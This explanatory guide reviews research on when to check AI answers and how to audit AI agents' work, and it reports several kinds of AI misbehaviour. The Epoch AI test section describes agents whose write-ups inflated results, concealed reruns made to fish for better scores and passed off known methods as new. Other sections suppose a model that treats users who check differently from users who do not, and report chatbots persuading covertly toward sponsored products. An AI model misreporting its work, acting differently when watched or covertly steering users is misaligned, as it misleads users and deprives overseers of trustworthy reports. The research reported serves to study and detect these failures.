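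Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Part of the group got random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though valid ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one. The random citations may have reduced trust relative to valid ones, unlike Li and Aral's bad links, because every citation in the answer was irrelevant and people could see its address by hovering over it.

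Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check. Still, random citations apparently raised trust only when people didn't check them. People who did check them trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 out of 10, against 7.73).

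### When a reliable assistant starts giving false answers

An assistant's track record is better evidence of its reliability than the links it provides, but a good record can also make people stop checking. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the US and Britain to answer questions about short news and history videos. One group had only the videos, while the others also had an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed them. For some participants, the assistant answered helpfully in the first two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

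Relying on the assistant made sense while it was giving helpful answers. Without the assistant, people who skipped the relevant part of a video were 30 to 37 percentage points less accurate than those who watched it, but its help narrowed the gap to 5 to 8 points. When the assistant began giving false answers, accuracy among those who skipped the relevant part fell to about 20%. They gave 45% of the answers on the shortest videos and 60% on the longer ones. Their confidence hardly changed, and average confidence across the experiment stayed near 4.5 out of 5.

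A few people did become suspicious. On the shortest videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 16% of answers, up from 8%. On longer videos, where checking took more time, the share rose only from 10% to 14%. The participants were paid crowdworkers with little to lose from a wrong answer, so they may check more when the answer matters to them.

Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

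Some people check too much. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half the time and recorded which web pages they opened. Some checked every answer because they wrongly believed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, and others never checked. How much people checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answers themselves. People were also more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot was friendlier.

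In that experiment, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. This is consistent with the danger of AI systems sharing errors, because the researchers had planted the chatbot's wrong answers, so a second assistant was not especially likely to repeat them.

### Whether warnings and prompts help

A warning can make people doubt an answer without making them check it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a June 2026 review that distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result. Most studies had measured only how much people relied on the AI.

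*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. The researchers added a reminder that the answer might be incomplete and a row of source labels below a chatbot's answer. Participants' intention to verify rose from 4.41 to 4.72 out of 7. The share who opened a panel of source information rose from 27% to 42%, but a difference that size could be due to chance in a group this small. The labels, such as "authoritative source A", did not lead to real sources, so the trial measured interest in checking and not whether anyone checked successfully.

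Villavicencio and colleagues also measured accuracy. They tested plain answers and three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty: one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and red shading on individual words.

| Display | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
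| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, possibly because people took the unshaded words as confirmed. When people saw scores for each step, they clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, apparently because the display itself felt like a check. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model by 2026, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a display with more accurate scores might do better.

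Hedged wording also has little effect in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When an answer made a checkable claim and the user replied to it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the claim. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to carrying on. The records don't include clicks, so they miss anyone who checked elsewhere. AI search also gives users fewer hedges to react to.

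Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people who had to commit to a judgement first were less likely to follow the AI blindly than people who got explanations. However, three prompts of this kind failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The prompts that work best also tend to annoy people most, according to the background research in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The homeowner can still try this approach by writing down a guess at the running costs before reading the answer. If the guess is far from the AI's figure, that is a reason to open the sources.

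Explanations seem to work better when they give people something to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations generally made people accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources they could verify reduced overreliance on wrong answers. Li and Aral's results don't contradict this, because a link helps people catch an error only if they open it.

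Lessons in using AI have had mixed results. In a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that those given two hours of training solved more science problems and judged good AI answers more accurately. The University of Warwick describes another short lesson that did not significantly reduce students' overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers and made them reject more of its correct ones. Telling people to be suspicious can lower their trust in all answers equally, without making them better at judging which ones to trust.

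### Trust by system and by subject

Lee and See argued that people should trust each function of a machine according to what it can do, rather than trust the machine as a whole. For AI assistants, that means judging each system separately on each subject.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and declined to answer the rest. The other rates below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). These percentages leave out the questions each model got right, so they are not overall error rates. As an illustration, suppose that each model knows the answers to 100 of 200 questions.

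| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers among 200 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 59 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 50 | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 11 | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 4 | 4% |

Models know different amounts, and a model that guesses often may also know more. An assistant that searches the web may do better than its underlying model would in a test of this kind. But a user who switched from Gemini 4 Argon to GPT-6.2 Astra and kept the same habits could accept many more invented facts without noticing any change in tone.

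Reliability also varies by subject within one system, as it did between health and shopping searches in Google's AI Overviews. Even if an assistant has been right about recipes for a year, the homeowner has little evidence that its advice on heat pumps is reliable.

### When a check is worth the time

A check pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

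Suppose that 11% of claims are wrong and that opening the source takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. If acting on a wrong claim would waste 50 minutes, the check saves an average of 0.11 × 0.80 × 50 = 4.4 minutes, so it is worth doing. If the mistake would waste only 20 minutes, the average saving is 1.8 minutes and the check is not worth doing. The break-even point is a loss of about 34 minutes.

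The 11%, like the rates for health and shopping in the table below, is the share of claims in AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, which is only a rough stand-in for an error rate. The 80% is an assumption. Changing the error rate moves the break-even point a long way:

| Kind of answer | Assumed error rate | Average saving if an error costs 50 minutes | Loss at which a three-minute check pays |
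| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overview, average claim | 11% | 4.4 minutes | 34 minutes |
| AI Overview, health | 5.2% | 2.1 minutes | 72 minutes |
| AI Overview, shopping | 14% | 5.6 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Model that guesses 59% of the time, in the example above | 37% | 14.8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Model that guesses 4% of the time, in the example above | 4% | 1.5 minutes | 98 minutes |

Even when errors are rare, an answer is worth checking if a mistake would cause a large loss. A wrong dose of medicine can do far more harm than losing 72 minutes. For the homeowner, a mistake about running costs might waste £2,000. If the homeowner's time is worth £20 an hour, three minutes of checking costs £1 and prevents an average loss of £176.

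A weaker check can be worthwhile if it is quick. In the earlier example of two assistants with shared errors, asking the second exposed 40% of the first one's mistakes. If asking takes one minute, it is worth doing when a mistake would lose you more than about 23 minutes. It would still miss most of the errors, so it can't replace opening the source when the loss would be large.

People already seem to consider, to some extent, how much effort a check takes. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's work took less effort than doing the task alone. A company that wants users to check its AI's answers could therefore do more by linking to the exact source passage than by adding another warning.

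The formula leaves out the value of practice. In a study reported by MIT News, 67 people judged news headlines and pictures over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news when a chatbot helped them, but by the fourth week they did about 15% worse without help than at the start. Someone who checks only when the formula supports it may gradually lose the ability to check well.

### How many spot-checks are enough

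The rule needs an error rate, and the homeowner can estimate one by checking a random sample of answers from one system on one subject. If a share *p* of the answers contain a fault, a single random check has a 1 − *p* chance of missing it. The chance that *n* independent checks all miss is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of answers, the homeowner has about a 95% chance of encountering it at least once in 299 checks. The chance that none of the checked answers has the fault is 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, just below 5%.

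| Share of answers with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting it | Time at three minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 26 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | About 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | About 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 150 hours |

These numbers are correct only if a check always detects a fault. If checks detect only 80% of faults, a fault that occurs in 1% of answers requires 373 checks.

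One person can find out in an afternoon whether an assistant makes frequent mistakes, but detecting rare ones takes more checks than most individuals can do. A group could divide the work if its members use the same system and share their results. If 299 checks find no mistakes, an error rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but the assistant may still make mistakes. The company may also replace the model soon afterwards, and the results might not apply to the new one.

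### Faults where nobody checks

The formula also assumes that the answers people check are as likely to be faulty as the ones they don't. Suppose an assistant gives the homeowner 1,000 answers, 100 of them about money. None of those 100 is misleading, but 90 of the other 900 are. The overall fault rate is 9%, so 32 random checks would probably reveal the fault. But if the homeowner checks only the answers about money, *p* is zero and the chance of missing the fault is 1, however many they check.

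A system could fairly easily distinguish users who check its answers from users who don't. The company that runs it may see which links a user opens and when the user asks for a source, and these habits are quite stable. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned more than 70% of the claims they replied to. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never checked at all. A model could even learn to treat the two groups differently without anyone planning it, because training on users' ratings penalises only the errors that users notice.

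The homeowner can make the checks harder to predict by rolling a die after each answer and checking the answer if the die shows a six. If the assistant gives ten misleading answers, the chance of checking at least one is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. If a check recognises only 80% of faults, the chance of catching at least one falls to 76%. Checking in a different browser also helps, because the assistant's company is less likely to see it.

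The die will sometimes land on an answer the homeowner can't check, such as a claim about a heat pump that only its manufacturer has tested. A recommendation that subtly favours an advertiser may also pass a check, because every statement in it can be true. A check has almost no chance of catching the fault in answers like these, and doing more spot-checks doesn't raise that chance.

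## Checking what an AI agent left out or reported wrongly

Checking a random sample of an agent's answers won't reveal a message that never reached the reader. Suppose the homeowner lets an agent sort the mail, and it discards an installer's note that a heat pump grant closes on Friday. Every sentence in the next morning's digest is true and every link works, so nothing in it prompts the homeowner to look further.

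*AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) places agents one level beyond AI search, because agents can also act on other companies' services for the user. People using AI search can open the cited pages, but an agent's user sees only the items the agent kept and its own account of what it did. To check that account, the user needs the items the agent discarded and records written by someone other than the agent.

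### Sampling what the agent threw away

The homeowner should first have the agent move rejected messages to a folder, and remove its permission to delete anything. Next, the homeowner should decide which messages count as having mattered, such as those they would have answered, paid or kept. They should then open a random sample from the folder rather than the newest hundred, which all come from the same few days.

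Suppose the agent discards 1,000 messages, and a random sample of 100 contains 2 that mattered. The best estimate is that 2% of the discards mattered, or 20 messages. But a sample this small is also consistent with quite different rates. The upper limit of the usual 95% interval is the rate *p* at which a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer such messages only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 7%

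The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit of about 0.2%, so the sample is consistent with between 2 and 70 lost messages.

| Messages opened | Messages that mattered | Estimated losses among 1,000 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 36 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 2 to 70 |
| 400 | 8 | 20 | 9 to 39 |

These intervals are slightly too wide, especially in the last row, because the homeowner has opened much of the folder and knows what is in that part.

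The share of important mail that the agent lost can be much higher than 2%. If 80 important messages reached the inbox and 20 didn't, the agent lost a fifth of them all. At the low end of the interval, it lost 2 of 82, or about 2%. At the high end, it lost 70 of 150, or almost half.

Some discarded messages are worth reading in full. If 50 of the 1,000 came from the bank or from people in the address book, the homeowner can read all 50 and sample the rest. Searching the folder for "deadline" or "invoice" also finds lost messages quickly, but it misses those that use other words, so it can't give a loss rate.

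### Comparing the agent's report with other records

Suppose the homeowner also asked the agent to collect quotes for a heat pump and book the best installer.

| Agent's report | Record to compare it with | What the record can't settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked five installers for quotes | Sent-mail folder | Whether it chose the right five |
| The lowest quote was £9,200 | The installers' own emails | What other installers would have charged |
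| Booked a survey for Tuesday | The installer's confirmation | Whether an earlier date was free |
| Paid a £150 deposit | Bank statement | Whether the deposit was necessary |
| Found no complaints about the installer | Browser history or server logs, if anyone keeps them | Whether a better search would have found some |

A record is useful for checking the agent's report only if the agent couldn't have written or changed it. A confirmation pasted into the digest is still part of that report, so the homeowner should open the original email or the bank's site.

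Researchers who compared agents' reports with what the agents did found serious omissions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at similar running times the gain that counted was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

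Both write-ups nevertheless reported inflated results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5's transcript describes its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all.

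The write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Checking them sentence by sentence would have missed much of the problem. It was visible in the transcripts, which included steps the write-ups omitted. Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

This was one difficult task, and both agents failed at it, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport tasks they complete successfully. Owen and Bye also couldn't tell how much the agents were cheating and how much they were confused. But a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar fault. It scored higher by partly rebuilding the published method, which it evidently knew from training, and never mentioned where the method came from.

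### What shopping agents overlook

A receipt shows what an agent bought, but not whether it was the best choice. Researchers can test whether agents choose well by building a shop in which they know every product. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces and wrote 52 requests, each with exactly one best product among about 70. Agents from five model families shopped in a neutral version of each marketplace and in a version that used eight common sales techniques to favour other products, without giving false facts about any of them. The agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% of runs in the version with sales techniques.

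The researchers also switched on the techniques one at a time in a general store, using GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting.

| Techniques in use | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favours certain products | 75.0% |
| Required costs that appear late | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
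| All eight | 51.7% |

Prominence affected whether agents bought a product as well as whether they looked at it. When one inferior product was in its normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents opened its page in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

With more reasoning, Sol's score with all eight techniques rose to 90%. But in a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same high-reasoning agent bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs and in none of the 50 runs with the techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both failed and successful runs, so the homeowner should give no weight to that claim in a report.

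In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a "Sponsored" label separately from that of the position sponsors pay for. They showed three models a grid of eight products and randomised the order, labels and prices. The label reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Agents apparently count the label against a product but still favour the position. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom row.

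Sellers can also influence agents through the wording of a listing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered agents two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 product. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price for GPT-4o but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, partly because Claude Sonnet reacted strongly to price. They ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so the exact percentages may not hold for other goods.

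People respond to such wording too. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between pairs of products. Adding a persuasive or discouraging sentence changed people's choices by 9.9 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37.2. The researchers conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people. That is true on average across order, ratings, price and wording, but wording alone swayed nine of the 17 models less than it swayed people.

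The homeowner's agent may also take the first quote that arrives. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), simulated restaurants and contractors sent offers to customers' agents, which accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Most models also contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. The homeowner can check for this by comparing the time of the booking with the times the other quotes reached the mailbox.

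Clear instructions help somewhat. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%. Most of the models in these studies are now old. Li and colleagues tested more recent ones and found that newer models resisted the sales techniques better. However, their mock shops combined more sales pressure than some real shops do, so the 17.3% comes from a stress test and doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary shops.

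### Repeating some of the work

The homeowner can redo a few tasks by hand, choosing them at random before reading the agent's reports. For purchases, it makes sense to start by sorting the products by total price and looking beyond the first page, where an agent is likely to have stopped.

Running the same request twice with different wording can also reveal a problem. Li and colleagues asked an agent for a product that was best on two features, such as a laptop's weight and battery life, and tried both orders. Among the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned feature in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Anyone trying this should stop both runs before payment. If swapping the two preferences changes the agent's pick, their order may have decided it.

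Giving the same task to another company's agent is quicker than repeating it by hand, and any disagreement between the two agents is worth following up. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have stopped at the same sponsored product.

### Whether the agent still saves time

If reading a discarded message takes 10 seconds, sampling 100 takes about 17 minutes and reading all 1,000 takes 167. Suppose the agent discards another 1,000 messages and loses 20 that matter. It saves the homeowner 167 minutes, so it's worth using if losing a message that matters is, on average, less bad than spending about 8 minutes reading. That threshold rises to 83 minutes if the agent actually loses only 2, and falls to less than two and a half if it loses 70. A homeowner who thinks losing one is as bad as spending half an hour reading can't decide from the first sample and should open more messages.

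METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used one of two AI models to speed up a program. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight hours. An extra hour of checking would use up more than a quarter of the 3.6 hours saved. The pilot didn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

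The time saved also depends on how much of the work someone has to redo. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, and the best two scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Agents can do some of the checking themselves. Li and colleagues had an agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying anything, whether it had searched enough and settled the relevant facts. In the general store, this raised how often GPT-5.6 Terra made the best purchase from 11.7% to 66.7%, but runs took 2.6 times as long. Putting similar advice in the agent's instructions raised the rate only to 30%, so a user who can change only the instructions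 can't get most of the gain.

The homeowner can also limit what the agent may do without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) reports that a few labels from the person, showing which purchases an agent may make unasked, set that limit better than any prompt or model the researchers tried.

### Tasks that leave no outside record

Some of an agent's work leaves a record you can check, such as a folder of discarded mail or a receipt for a purchase. There is no such record of a web search the agent never ran or a phone call nobody recorded. If an agent gathers news from the open web, no list exists of the stories it could have included, so you have nothing to sample. Reports that something wasn't found, such as "no complaints found", are hard to check for the same reason.

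The homeowner can create some records in advance by asking installers to quote by email instead of phone, or by giving the news agent a fixed list of feeds that the homeowner can also open. The homeowner can also save the shop's search results on the day of a purchase, since prices and stock change.

No receipt or log records why the agent chose one installer over another. The homeowner can test the agent's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the task again. If the agent says it chose an installer for the ten-year guarantee, it should choose differently when the homeowner changes that guarantee to two years.

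## Whether users can notice that an assistant is steering them

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant which heat pump to buy, and it recommends one whose maker pays for recommendations. An unpaid assistant might have recommended the same pump in the same words, or it might have put a different one first. The homeowner can't tell whether they were steered, because that depends on how the answer differs from the one a neutral assistant would have given, and they see only the answer they got.

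Researchers can test whether an assistant steers people without their noticing. They give some people a neutral assistant and others a slanted one, compare what the two groups choose, and then ask whether anyone noticed the slant.

### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. Unknown to them, the software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to treat as sponsored. Someone choosing blindly would therefore take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

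Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the mildest version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the others, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One persuasive version came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

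| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

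People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search page and 26.8% of the time with a neutral chatbot, a gap that could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, and the five models did not differ significantly. Of every 100 people who used the openly persuasive chatbot, about 61 chose a sponsored book. Judging by the neutral version, about 27 would have done so anyway, so persuasion accounts for the other 34. None of the 61 could know whether persuasion had changed their choice.

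Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the share of sponsored choices was still 14 points higher than with neutral descriptions.

The chatbots rarely made false claims, and demonstrably false praise was only about three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Instead, the chatbots wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book, linked it to the reader's tastes, and added caveats about its rivals or described them flatly. Participants chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot had hedged about the alternatives. The models picked their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the hedging changed people's minds. A reader who checked such an answer claim by claim would find little wrong with it, because much of the slant was in what the chatbot wrote about the other books.

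### How the detection score works

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's score was the share of those named books that really were sponsored, and anyone who had reported no bias scored zero. For the openly persuasive chatbot, the average works out as:

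22.3% who reported bias × 80.1% of their named books correct ≈ 17.9%

People who suspected the chatbot usually knew which books it was promoting, even when it hid the persuasion (68% correct), so most failures came from people not noticing anything.

The score can overstate how much participants noticed, because naming one sponsored book correctly earns full marks even if they missed several others. It can also understate it, because someone who saw the "Sponsored" labels and thought of them as ordinary advertising might honestly answer that the chatbot wasn't biased, and would score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, which would explain why the score reached only 35.1% in that group.

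A feeling of being steered is also weak evidence of steering. About 11% of people reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, and only 38% of the books they named were sponsored, against 20% for blind guessing. Suppose that one assistant in ten is openly persuasive and the rest behave like the neutral version. A user who senses bias is then right about 19% of the time:

(0.1 × 0.223) / (0.1 × 0.223 + 0.9 × 0.107) ≈ 19%

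A user who senses no steering still has an 8.8% chance of talking to a persuasive assistant, barely less than the 10% chance before the conversation. If persuasive assistants hide their steering, the chance is 9.6% for a user who senses none and 13% for a user who senses some.

Complaints would not reveal much either. If asked, about 1,460 of 10,000 people using the concealed version would report bias, but so would about 1,070 of 10,000 people using the neutral one. Satisfaction also doesn't help, because participants were about equally confident in every version that their book suited them, at roughly 3.8 out of 5.

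### Judging a reply and using one

People are much better at noticing manipulation when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about "dark patterns", which are designs or replies that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Each person read eleven short scenarios, each with a neutral and a manipulative chatbot reply to the same request, and said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

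In one scenario, the user asks what colour of light helps with falling asleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps with their prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised this as manipulative, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 recognised replies padded to prolong the conversation, and only 17 recognised excessive flattery. Many people took the praise for ordinary politeness, and one said, "I would have been subtly influenced."

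The gap between 31 of 34 here and 22.3% in the book experiment probably has several causes. The interviewers put the neutral reply, which a real user never sees, next to the manipulative one. They also asked about manipulation in every scenario, so most people would have guessed what to look for after a few. The lamps were out of place in an answer about sleep, whereas a shopper expects a bookshop's chatbot to recommend books. And the participants had no task of their own to finish. Some who missed a manipulative reply said everything seemed fine because it had answered the user's question.

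The participants were few and young. Every pair contained a manipulative reply, so the study can't show how often people would mistake an honest reply for a manipulative one.

*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. They could flag any reply that seemed manipulative. Some were briefed on these tactics beforehand and others got warnings during the chat, but 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies.

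Participants also went along with the tactic they noticed most almost as often as with one they rarely noticed. They flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or experiences, more than any other kind, yet followed its suggestion 73% of the time. When it flattered or agreed with them excessively, they flagged 4% of the replies and followed its suggestion 77% of the time. In Shi and colleagues' interviews, only one of the 31 people who recognised the lamp promotion preferred that reply, but what people say in an interview doesn't show whether they would resist the promotion in practice.

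### Summaries that lean one way

An assistant can shift opinions without any conversation by choosing which facts go into a summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries drew only on the results on the page, so any effect came from selection and emphasis, not new information.

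Participants then rated the food or practice from 1 (bad) to 6 (good).

| AI summary on the page | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits only, at the top | 3.89 |
| Benefits only, in the middle | 3.74 |
| None | 3.43 |
| Harms only, in the middle | 3.17 |
| Harms only, at the top | 2.92 |

Averaged over both positions, each kind of summary moved opinion by almost 0.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a modest effect on one reader, but a search engine shows the same kind of summary to millions. Summaries of the harms also reduced people's stated likelihood of consuming the product from 3.45 to 3.10. Summaries of the benefits were followed by a small increase, which could be due to chance.

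The researchers asked whether the page had contained an AI summary, but not whether people had noticed the slant. 387 people answered incorrectly. Excluding them left the results much the same, so recognising a summary as AI-written didn't seem to protect people from the slant. Readers trusted the summaries about equally whether they covered benefits or harms. The experiment measured opinions minutes after people saw the page, and the links didn't work, so nobody could look further.

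In Wang, Goyal and colleagues' *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people rated four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. They saw the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. The researchers had reversed the verdicts in some summaries, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

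A summary shifted people's attitudes about 0.9 points towards its verdict on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews and were more likely to say that they lacked information.

Participants seem to have underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence. Still, a shopper can act on the finding by reading a few reviews before the summary, or at least some afterwards.

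### Tests that a user can run

None of these experiments gave people a way to test the assistant, so they don't show how often such tests would catch real steering. But the homeowner can get some of the missing answers by changing one thing at a time and asking again. Each attempt should be in a new chat, because an assistant that can see its earlier answer may stick to it.

| Test | What it can reveal | Innocent reason for the same result |
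| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the framing | Advice that follows the wording of the question | The two questions really do call for different answers |
| Swap the names | A preference for a brand or party | The assistant knows something relevant about it |
| Ask from a fresh account | Advice that depends on stored information about the user | The stored information is relevant |
| Ask for the best case against the advice | A serious drawback that the first answer left out | A short answer had no room for it |

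To reverse the framing, the homeowner could ask "Why should I replace my boiler with a heat pump?" in one chat and "Why should I keep my boiler?" in another. If each answer endorses whatever the question assumes, the assistant is probably agreeing just to please the homeowner, and neither answer is much use as advice. This test is good at detecting flattery and easy agreement, which people often miss in a single reply, but poor at detecting paid promotion. If the assistant recommends the same manufacturer's pump in both chats, the recommendation may be a paid promotion or an honest assessment.

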